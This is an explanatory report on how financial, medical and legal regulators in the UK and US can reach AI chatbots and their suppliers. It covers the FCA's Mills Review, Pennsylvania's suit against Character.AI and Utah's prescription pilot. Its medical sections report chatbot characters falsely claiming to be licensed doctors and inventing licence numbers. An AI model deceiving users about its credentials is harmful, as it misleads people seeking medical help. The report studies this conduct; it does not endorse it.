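The 2001 Order also exempts advice in newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated news or information services, provided that the principal purpose of the publication as a whole is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people into deals. A general-purpose chatbot would meet the purpose condition, but it is less clear that a private reply written for one person belongs to a news or information service.

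There is also a practical objection. If the pension answer is regulated advice, every developer whose chatbot gives such answers in the UK commits an offence unless it is authorised. Most would probably block the answers rather than seek authorisation, and some already have usage policies against tailored financial advice. People who cannot afford an adviser would lose a source of help, and only about 9% of consumers take traditional regulated advice. This is a good reason for the FCA to be careful, but it does not change what the Order means.

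Fatchett's side seems to have the stronger argument about the content of the answers and the weaker one about the business condition. The FCA therefore goes further than the law justifies when it says flatly that chatbot users aren't receiving regulated advice, at least for questions like the one about the pension. Ofcom's reading of the Online Safety Act is more secure, because the Act's definitions leave out a picture shown only to the person who requested it. The financial legislation doesn't exclude the pension answer as clearly. The FCA's power is untested, and only a prosecution or a court ruling would show whether it exists.

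### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, published the review of AI in retail finance on 6 July 2026, after 140 written submissions. He found that a regulatory perimeter based on activities "remains broadly sound", because a firm that uses AI to give advice faces the same tests as a firm that uses people.

Mills nevertheless saw three sources of growing pressure. General-purpose chatbots can shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Regulated firms complain that they may not offer the personalised help that unregulated AI companies give freely. And as developers add subscriptions, referral deals and paid placement, business very similar to regulated business could become established outside the perimeter before anyone supervises it.

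The review drew on an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with a bank account, carried out between 21 and 29 April 2026. The pollsters set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability so that the sample would resemble the population. Three of the results need some care:

- The review's summary gives the share who trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice as about 26%. The statement people agreed with was that such tools provide reliable financial *information or advice*, and more people disagreed with it (36%) than agreed. Among those who already used AI for financial services, 57% agreed.
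- One in five, according to the summary, are open to AI making decisions for them. The respondents were judging a description of an imaginary product that acted on its own within goals they had set, and 20% said they were likely to use it. Support was higher for AI that acts only with permission (30%) and for AI that merely assists (36%).
- Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. The rest either did not know or believed that some protection existed.

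Among people who did any budgeting, saving, bill-paying or investing, 16% used AI to help, a lower share than the interest in future products might suggest. Most of those users had it explain, summarise or compare, which is closer to the ISA question than to the pension question.

The last result matters most for the perimeter. People who don't know about a gap in protection take risks they would otherwise avoid, so the gap does more harm. Someone who knows that a chatbot's recommendation carries no protection can pay for an adviser or check the answer elsewhere.

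Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter within three to six months. The review would look at how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might result. The FCA would also take legal advice on disputed points, including how to distinguish advice from guidance in a conversation and how the business condition applies to general-purpose tools. It could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change neither. In the longer term, Mills wanted the FCA to seek new powers, including direct powers under the UK's general consumer law.

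Mills recommended the timetable of three to six months for determining whether the perimeter should expand, and the FCA's board could decline it. PYMNTS nevertheless reported that the FCA had "given itself" that time. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech". In the same article, the wealth managers' trade body PIMFA welcomed the recommendation and asked for a level playing field for regulated firms.

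The three to six months run from 6 October 2026 to 6 January 2027. By early December there was no public sign that the review had begun. Rusu said in October that the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, but EconoTimes did not report which one it had left out, so the perimeter review may not be among the six. The Treasury, which would have to change the law, is also at an early stage. At a meeting on 30 April 2026, the minister responsible and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together to understand how AI affects the perimeter, according to HM Treasury (2026).

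### The American test: personal advice and publishing

US law also regulates investment advice as an activity, under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. An investment adviser is, roughly, anyone in the business of advising others for compensation, directly or in writing, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Advisers must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, or with a state. Companies that give advice through software can also be advisers, and the SEC has long registered "robo-advisers", companies whose programs choose investments for clients.

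The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of general and regular circulation. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the adviser registration of Christopher Lowe's company after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. Lowe kept selling newsletters with market commentary and recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular stocks, and the SEC sued to stop their publication.

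The Court ruled for Lowe, holding that the exclusion covered his newsletters because they offered every subscriber the same commentary and did not respond to any one reader's portfolio or needs. The exclusion applied as long as the communications remained "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the kind of personal relationship of trust that an adviser has with a client. The newsletters also had to offer genuine commentary rather than paid stock promotion, and to appear regularly rather than be timed to particular market events.

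A chatbot that reads a user's statement and recommends switching a named pension fund fails this test on almost every point. It writes the answer for one person, based on that person's holdings, and nobody else receives it. A user who returns every week with new documents is much more like an adviser's client than a newsletter subscriber. The developer could more easily defend the general answer about shares and bonds, because its content is impersonal, but would still have to explain how a private reply counts as a publication with a regular circulation.

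To treat a developer that does not qualify as a publisher as an investment adviser, the SEC would still have to show that the developer is in the business of advising on securities and is compensated for it. A subscription fee may count as compensation, but the business condition raises the same difficulty as its counterpart in Britain. A developer that sells a general assistant would say that it advises on securities only when a customer happens to ask.

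Britain's exemption for publishers depends on the main purpose of the publication, which helps a general-purpose chatbot. The American exemption depends on whether the advice is personal, which counts against any chatbot that tailors its answers. Lowe's newsletters would probably have failed the British test, because their main purpose was to advise on investments.

The US Constitution may also limit what the SEC can do. Three of the eight justices who decided *Lowe* thought that the newsletters were not exempt under the Act but that the free-speech guarantee protected them. They distinguished professionals who exercise judgment for a particular client, and whom the state can license, from speakers who address the public at large. A developer could claim the same protection for general market commentary, but that would be much harder to defend for advice on one user's pension.

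## Laws that cover licensed people: medicine, therapy and legal help

Legislators regulated medicine, therapy and legal work mainly by controlling who may do them. A state examines would-be doctors, licenses those who pass and forbids everyone else to practise. A licensing board, the public body that runs such a system, has two powers, only one of which is much use against a chatbot company.

Boards most often use their power to discipline, such as by taking away a licence. This affects AI only through the professionals who use it, like the doctor who sent a patient the software's answer about a blood thinner. Courts have treated lawyers in a similar way. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, but OpenAI had no law licence that anyone could suspend.

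The other power is to stop unlicensed practice, which means doing work that the law reserves for licence holders, or claiming to be one, without a licence. Here the lack of a licence is the reason for acting. State medical boards or attorneys general typically handle such cases, according to the law firm blog Health Law Advisor, and they often have to ask a court for an order. Boards made up of practising professionals have a further reason to go to court, because asking a judge to stop a competitor carries less antitrust risk than ordering the competitor to stop. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board could face an antitrust case for telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because practising dentists controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it.

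### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with them. Its more than 20 million monthly users have created over 18 million characters, some of which are presented as doctors.

In February 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State, which includes the state's licensing boards, assigned 12 employees to find chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. It also set up a complaint system called "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot", which had received 18 complaints by May (White, 2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*).

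On 1 May the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, in a state court. According to the board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie from many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April users had interacted with it about 45,500 times.

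The investigator wrote about feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

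The board relied on Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or attempting to offer to practise it. The Act lets the board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that it has injured anyone, and the board alleged no injury. According to Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, the board's lawyers argued that giving a false licence number is in itself unlicensed practice. They asked the court to order the company to stop. The Shapiro Administration, the state governor's office, said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the court considers the case.

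Character.AI replied that it already warned users that its characters are not real people, that everything they say should be treated as fiction and that users should not rely on them for professional advice, according to AP (2026). This defence is stronger for a role-playing site than it would be for ChatGPT. An actor who plays a doctor on television does not practise medicine, and many of Emilie's users may have understood that they were taking part in a story. But Emilie, unlike a television actor, answered a user's question about depression and then supplied a licence number. The warnings could even count against the company, because the state may use them to show that the company knew the law, as Cooley points out.

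The company also said that users, not its staff, create the characters. Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, told Payne that this raises the question of how far a developer must police what its users make. The answer may differ for different parts of the conversation, because a user may have written that Emilie was a psychiatrist, but the company's model wrote the replies, including the licence number. This distinction could also matter if the company relies on the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

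The court may not have to decide whether software can practise medicine, because the board sued the company, Character Technologies, and Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes count a corporation as a person. The board argues that the company broke the law by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor.

Character Technologies has since entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets companies reorganise or sell their business under a court's protection. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge in Delaware to address privacy and the protection of minors before letting the company sell its data. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but not government actions to enforce regulatory powers, so the board can probably continue to seek its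 order. If another company takes over the service, the board may have to pursue the new owner. No ruling in the Pennsylvania case had become public by early December 2026.

### Claiming to be a doctor and practising medicine

Pennsylvania's Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise it, or claiming that authority in any other way. Lawyers group these into two "prongs": falsely claiming to be a doctor, even without treating anybody, and treating patients without a licence, whatever title the person uses.

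Emilie is an easy case under the prong about claims. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, who work on health law and bioethics, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that few similar cases will follow. They think a chatbot that claims a medical licence is probably a design mistake, and that companies have good reason to correct it now that a medical board has sued over one. Boards would then have to prove that conversations with chatbots that don't claim a licence amounted to practising medicine.

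That is particularly hard in mental health, where therapists use conversation to learn about a patient's symptoms and often to treat them. A chat can therefore move from sympathy to assessment to therapy with no clear boundary between them. With a human, a court can look at circumstances such as an appointment, a session fee or a clinic. A chatbot is always available, usually for a flat monthly price, and the same user may also use it for homework. The three authors conclude that chatbots may need rules of their own.

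Some chatbots were still claiming to be licensed doctors in June 2026, when the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a doctor character or wrote a description of one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

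The results support the prediction for the large general-purpose chatbots but not yet for companion apps. Five of those apps still made the mistake a month after Pennsylvania sued. Replika told Spotlight PA that it had taken measures in response to the concerns in the lawsuit. Kindroid said that its model invents a licence number to suit the role, just as it would invent a patient's history.

Some of the five results are worse than others. Replika's character at first said that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who tells a character this knows where the claim came from and is hard to deceive. Dr. Jenna is closer to Emilie, because a stranger could find the character and believe it.

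### Three conversations under Pennsylvania's law

In the simplest case, an anxious student asks a companion character whether it is a real doctor. The character says yes, gives a licence number and advises the student to sleep more. The advice is harmless, but the false claim is enough for the medical board to act. The company would argue that the conversation was fiction, but that argument is weaker when the user asks sincerely. California has passed AB 489, a law aimed at such claims.

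In another conversation, a user tells a general-purpose chatbot about three weeks of little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless spending. The reply begins "I'm not a doctor", then says that the user has bipolar disorder and recommends a particular drug and a starting dose. The chatbot has not claimed to hold a licence, so the board would have to show that giving this reply was practising medicine. Pennsylvania defines medicine as the art and science of curing diseases and preserving health. That definition easily covers the reply, but it also covers a fitness instructor's advice, so a court would probably look for a narrower test.

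A sensible test would be whether somebody assessed a particular person's symptoms and recommended treatment. The chatbot's reply meets that test, and the disclaimer does little to help the company, because a person who says "I'm no doctor" and then diagnoses an illness and recommends a drug and dose is still doing a doctor's work. Derek Leben, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that AI companies increasingly argue that they only provide information available elsewhere on the internet. That argument would be stronger if the chatbot had listed possible causes and suggested seeing a doctor. The board has a reasonable case against the reply that gave a diagnosis and dose, but Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI will not settle the question, because that suit is about false claims.

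The hardest case is a conversation that lasts four months, in which a widower talks to a companion app every night about his wife's death. The app offers sympathy and suggests that he write down his worst thoughts and check whether they are true, a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The next evening it asks whether this helped. It never mentions an illness or claims a qualification. Any one of its messages could have come from a friend, a priest or a self-help book, but together they resemble a course of therapy.

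The medical board would struggle to show that this was the practice of medicine. It might also be the wrong board, because Pennsylvania licenses psychologists and counsellors through other boards, each with its own statute. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. told 13 technology companies that it is illegal to give mental health advice without a licence, AP reported. Taken literally, that would outlaw the widower's app and much of the advice that friends and priests give. The letter is evidence of how these officials want to enforce the law, but no court has to accept their reading. Some legislatures have settled the question by passing laws about AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

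Of these conversations, the widower's is the closest to a jurisdictional gap. Boards exist partly to protect people from unqualified therapists, but they have no clear power over an app that does a therapist's work without being called a therapist. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft model guidelines on AI. Cooley describes the group's task as concerning AI tools used in the practice of medicine, so it may not help with apps whose makers say they don't practise medicine.

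### Utah's medical board and the prescription chatbot

Pennsylvania's board went to court to stop a chatbot. Utah's could only ask the state to stop one.

In January 2026 Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, work that state law normally reserves for licensed prescribers. Utah's Office of AI Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In this case, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed.

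The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, for instance to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list of medicines included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

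The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce reminded the members that the board serves "in an advisory capacity". It said that a licensed doctor was checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and that the system could not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances.

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing has the power to stop unlicensed prescribing, but it chose to allow the pilot under a law the legislature had passed for that purpose. The board's problem was therefore a policy disagreement with its own state rather than a jurisdictional gap. A stronger medical practice act would not have resolved that disagreement while the AI office could still set the rule aside.

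In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. A doctor checked every renewal during this period. The board was more worried about the later stage, when the agreement allows the system to send renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor has seen them, once each group of medicines has passed a test of 250 prescriptions and the AI office approves.

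The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that meets the AI office, and the state removed two medicines from Doctronic's list. The office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, according to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the board. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes further pilots, including one in which AI may diagnose and treat mild acne. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

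Utah also requires every prescription in these pilots to be issued under a doctor's name and licence, which again gives the state someone it can discipline if the AI makes a bad decision. This is a practical way to keep a licensing system working when software does most of the job, as long as the doctor has enough time and information to supervise it.

Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Payne that the state's permission had no bearing on FDA regulation. But Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Inquirer's reporter whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Character.AI maintains that its characters only pretend to practise medicine. A company could escape both regulators by persuading the FDA that its chatbot was practising medicine and a medical board that it was not. But Chris Robertson,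 a law professor at Boston University, told Payne that software can practise medicine and still be a medical device.

### Legal advice in the United States

Lawyers have a similar monopoly in the United States, but each state decides what counts as practising law and who may stop people doing it without a licence. In Florida the state bar investigates and takes cases to the state supreme court. In Texas a committee appointed by the state supreme court can sue. In New York the attorney general can sue, and unlicensed practice is also a crime. These bodies can act against people who are not lawyers, so a chatbot company's lack of a law licence does not protect it.

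Courts have long distinguished general information from advice on one person's problem, as the U.S. Supreme Court did for investment newsletters in *Lowe*. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of a do-it-yourself book of advice and forms for wills and trusts because the author was addressing the public, not advising a particular reader. A chatbot that reads a tenant's lease and drafts a reply to the landlord is much more like a lawyer than like that book.

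Texas has tried to apply its ban on unlicensed legal practice to software. A state committee sued the maker of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in wills, leases and other documents. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was unlicensed practice. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to exempt software that carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside.

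The episode suggests that the ban on practising law can cover software that never claims to be a lawyer, because the judge ruled against a product that carried a disclaimer. It also shows how quickly a legislature can remove the power to enforce the ban against such software. In Texas, a chatbot company with a prominent disclaimer can now argue that the committee has no case, whereas a similar disclaimer would be a weak defence for a chatbot that diagnosed an illness in Pennsylvania.

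Action against AI legal services has come mainly from outside the state bars. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, accusing it of unlicensed legal practice.

### Legal advice in England and Wales

In England and Wales anyone may give legal advice for money, because it is not one of the six activities that the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves for authorised people. Those activities are appearing in court for someone else, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents about land and property, some probate work, the work of notaries, and administering oaths. Doing any of them without authorisation is a crime.

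Suppose a tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the landlord can keep a deposit and loses £900 because the answer was wrong. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, can't act against the developer, because the developer is not authorised and did not need to be. If a solicitor had copied the same answer into a letter, the SRA could have disciplined them, and the tenant could have complained to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about authorised lawyers but not software companies.

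A few other rules might apply. Pretending to be a solicitor is a crime, so a character like Emilie with a false solicitor's number could get its maker into trouble. Immigration advice has its own law and regulator, and an unqualified person may not give it in the course of a business. A chatbot that told someone how to fill in a visa application would therefore raise harder legal questions than one that explained tenancy deposits.

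This gap is real, but it predates AI. Parliament has long allowed unqualified people to give general legal advice, partly because competition keeps it cheap. In 2020, an independent review led by Stephen Mayson at University College London recommended that all providers of legal services, including those that use technology, be required to register, but the government did not adopt this. Chatbots have made the gap more important because far more people can now get legal advice from outside the regulated system.

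Garfield AI voluntarily sought authorisation from the SRA, which in 2025 authorised it as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. It helps small businesses and individuals recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a first reminder letter to a claim in the small claims court. Garfield had a better reason than most chatbot companies to seek authorisation, because taking a client's case through the courts can amount to conducting litigation, which is a reserved activity.

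The SRA attached conditions to Garfield that it could not impose on ChatGPT. Named solicitors are responsible for what the system produces, the firm must have insurance, and the client has to approve each step. The system is also not allowed to propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. A Garfield customer who receives a bad letter can hold a solicitor responsible and complain to an ombudsman, while someone who gets the same letter from a general-purpose chatbot can do neither.

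### The free-speech objection

Advice consists of words, and the US Constitution protects speech. Critics of licensing argue that a state silences people before they speak when it forbids them to give advice without its permission. If a court agrees, the result depends largely on how strictly it examines the law. Under "strict scrutiny", the state must show that the law is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Under "intermediate scrutiny", the law only has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

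In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it accepted that a state may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. A surgeon needs a patient's consent, for example, and the state can dictate some of what the surgeon must explain to get it. The distinction between conduct and speech is harder to apply to professionals whose work consists entirely of talking.

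In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, had sued. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech according to its viewpoint, because it allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but not to help the client change it. They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

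Chatbot companies can now cite the Supreme Court for the point that talk therapy is speech, but the ruling helps them less than it appears to because Colorado's law controlled what a licensed counsellor could say. A ban on unlicensed practice applies whatever view the speaker takes, so a state could forbid an unlicensed app to provide therapy without favouring any kind of therapy.

*Upsolve v. James* is closer to the chatbot question because it concerns people without a licence. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to help New Yorkers respond to debt lawsuits by filling in a simple form. In 2022 a federal judge blocked New York from enforcing its ban on unlicensed legal practice against them. The federal appeals court overturned that order in September 2025. It agreed that the ban restricted the volunteers' speech but held that the restriction did not depend on the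 content of their message, so the judge should have applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny. Upsolve can argue that *Chiles*, which was decided later, now requires a stricter test.

Courts have differed over remote medical advice. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that the state could not punish Ronald Hines, a vet, for advising pet owners by email without physically examining their animals. But Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that in 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a New Jersey licence before consulting patients there by video or phone. The judges found that the rule fitted a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and did not trigger strict scrutiny.

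The states' main reply to the free-speech objection is that a licence requirement controls who may treat patients, not which opinions people may hold, and that states have imposed such requirements for centuries. The reply is strong for the chatbot that diagnosed bipolar disorder and recommended a dose, since medical licences have always covered that kind of work. It is weaker for the widower's app, because states have never required a licence to comfort the bereaved.

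States may punish people who give a false licence number or otherwise lie about their qualifications to obtain money or trust, and the Constitution gives such lies little protection. A company could still argue that Emilie's claim was part of a story, and the Constitution strongly protects fiction.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued that it does in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the argument at that early stage. If other courts take the same view, companies will lose much of the free-speech defence, though they could still argue that users have a right to receive the information.

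## Companies behind the AI: suppliers and foreign developers

Medical boards and the FCA struggle with general-purpose chatbots mainly because it is unclear whether a conversation counts as medicine or investment advice. In other cases the law clearly covers the conduct, as when a lender rejects an applicant or a company processes personal data by storing people's photographs. The regulator's difficulty is that the company controlling the AI is either abroad or a supplier that sells to a regulated firm but has no regulator of its own.

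### A credit union and its lending model

A credit union is a cooperative that takes savings from its members and lends to them. In the United States, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federally chartered credit unions and insures the savings in most of the others. Few credit unions can afford to develop their own AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that credit unions use other companies' models for loan decisions, risk management, stress tests and customer support.

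Suppose a credit union buys a model that scores loan applications, and the model starts rejecting almost everyone who is self-employed. Because lending is the credit union's business, the NCUA's examiners can ask how it chose the model, how it checks the results and what its contract with the supplier allows. They can press it to correct the problem or stop using the model, but they cannot examine the supplier. If the supplier refuses to show how it tested the model, the examiners may never find out. And if forty other credit unions use the same model, the examiners have to address the fault separately at each one.

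The NCUA has already handled one AI lending problem by acting against the lender. GAO reports that an NCUA regional director sent a letter, as an informal action, to a credit union whose AI-driven program approved loans instantly without the usual steps, such as verifying the borrower's income. The agency criticised the credit union's governance, reporting and risk controls.

Under federal law, the three main bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) can regulate and examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them on its own premises. They can also seek corrections directly from the supplier. This power may not cover every AI product, because a supplier that licenses a model for the bank to run could argue that it has only sold software, while one that scores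 applications on its own computers is performing a service for the bank.

Officials at most of the seven federal financial regulators told GAO that their existing powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI use by the firms they oversee. NCUA officials disagreed, citing their agency's lack of power over suppliers as one reason.

The gap is only partial, because the credit union remains answerable for every loan decision. A rejected applicant might also be able to sue the supplier, as a job applicant sued a maker of hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*. And the NCUA could improve its supervision of AI without action by Congress. Its guidance on model risk management dates from 2016 and covers only interest-rate risk models. GAO recommended broader guidance and the NCUA generally agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in June 2026.

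### The dispute over the NCUA's lapsed power

Congress gave the NCUA power over suppliers in 1998, when financial firms were preparing their computers for the year 2000, and let the power expire on 31 December 2001. GAO suggested in 2003, 2015 and 2025 that Congress consider restoring it.

The agency's own position has changed. Todd Harper, a former NCUA chairman, argued for the power in American Banker's *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it*. He described an incident at a technology supplier in which the companies involved would not tell the NCUA for several days how many credit unions had been affected. A third party eventually volunteered a partial list. The NCUA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in *Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the agency still needed the power.

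Kyle Hauptman, the current chairman, is much less keen. In an April 2025 letter that GAO printed with its findings, he left the decision to Congress but warned that more power over suppliers could reduce the quality and quantity of the services credit unions can buy. Banks hold ten times the deposits that credit unions do, so suppliers already concentrate on banks, and a new burden might lead some to leave the credit union market.

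The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), on which the heads of the federal financial regulators sit, has made a similar shift. In December 2024 it asked Congress to give powers over suppliers to both the NCUA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Oversight Council Argues for More Control Over FinTech* (2024). In its summary of recommendations a year later, with Hauptman now a member, FSOC (2025) asked for these powers only for the housing agency. In its own report to Congress, the *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026), the NCUA warns that credit unions may be unable to see how well their suppliers protect themselves, but does not ask for power over those suppliers.

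The industry's main argument is that the NCUA can get what it needs from other regulators. America's Credit Unions' *Highlighting Treasury priorities to advance credit union mission* cites FSOC and the NCUA as agreeing that the agency can already obtain information about suppliers this way. This works for a supplier that also serves banks, because a bank supervisor may have examined it. It failed in Harper's incident because the product served only credit unions, so bank supervisors had nothing to share.

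Hauptman's warning has a similar weakness, because a supplier that serves both banks and credit unions already faces examination by bank supervisors and would escape little by dropping credit unions. The new cost would fall mainly on companies that serve only credit unions, and some small ones might well stop serving them. But no other federal supervisor is likely to have examined these companies.

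On 2 September 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026*. For credit unions, most of its effect would come from deleting the subsection under which the old power expired. It would also give the housing agency a similar power. The House Financial Services Committee approved an earlier version in 2022 by 24 votes to 22, according to *NCUA Third-Party Vendor Authority*, a briefing from NAFCU, a trade group that opposed the bill. The full House never voted on that version. The new bill went to the same committee on the day Foster introduced it and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

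The Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group for credit unions that serve the armed forces, objected the next day. Its chief advocacy officer, Stverak (2026), pointed out that Foster had justified the bill by citing the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks, yet the revived power would cover almost any service a credit union buys. The power has no threshold for size or risk, so it would cover a contractor with a routine job as well as the company that processes members' accounts. Credit unions fund the NCUA, so they would pay for the extra examiners. Stverak also argued that regulatory power does not by itself produce security, since federal agencies have plenty of it and still reported 32,211 information-security incidents in fiscal year 2023.

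The figure for incidents proves little, because nobody knows how many there would have been with weaker oversight. The complaint about breadth describes the bill fairly, though GAO describes the bank supervisors' power in very similar terms. Stverak was willing to discuss a power limited to cybersecurity. That would help with an incident like Harper's, but it would do nothing about the lending model, which could be secure and still reject the self-employed.

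### Britain's list of critical suppliers

Britain's power over suppliers is narrower and applies only to companies that ministers name. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers) and the FCA can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024).

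The UK's critical third parties regime began on 1 January 2025, but no companies were designated under it for eighteen months. In October 2025 an outage at a cloud provider disrupted many financial firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). On 10 July the Treasury announced its first four designations, covering companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. They took effect three days later.

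The Treasury has designated cloud companies, some of which also develop AI, but the July list had no company whose main business is AI models. Suppose a bank runs its customer service on an Anthropic model that it reaches through Amazon's cloud. The regulators could ask Amazon how quickly it would restore the service after a failure, but Amazon's designation would give them no power over Anthropic, even if the fault lay in the model. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

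The Treasury will probably designate more suppliers over time, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). From 2027, regulated firms will have to give the regulators more detail about the companies they depend on, which should make it easier to spot an AI developer that many banks rely on. The European Union had already designated 19 technology suppliers under a similar regime, its Digital Operational Resilience Act.

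The British regime would not help the rejected borrowers either. Designated suppliers must meet operational resilience rules, which require them to prevent and recover from failures in the services on which the financial system depends. The rules do not cover whether a model scores applicants fairly, and a small company that sells lending models to a few dozen lenders would be very unlikely to qualify as critical. The regime does avoid the breadth that Stverak complained about, because a routine contractor will never be designated. But the regulators have no direct power over a supplier until the Treasury designates it, however badly its product performs.

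### The insurance regulators' plan to register suppliers

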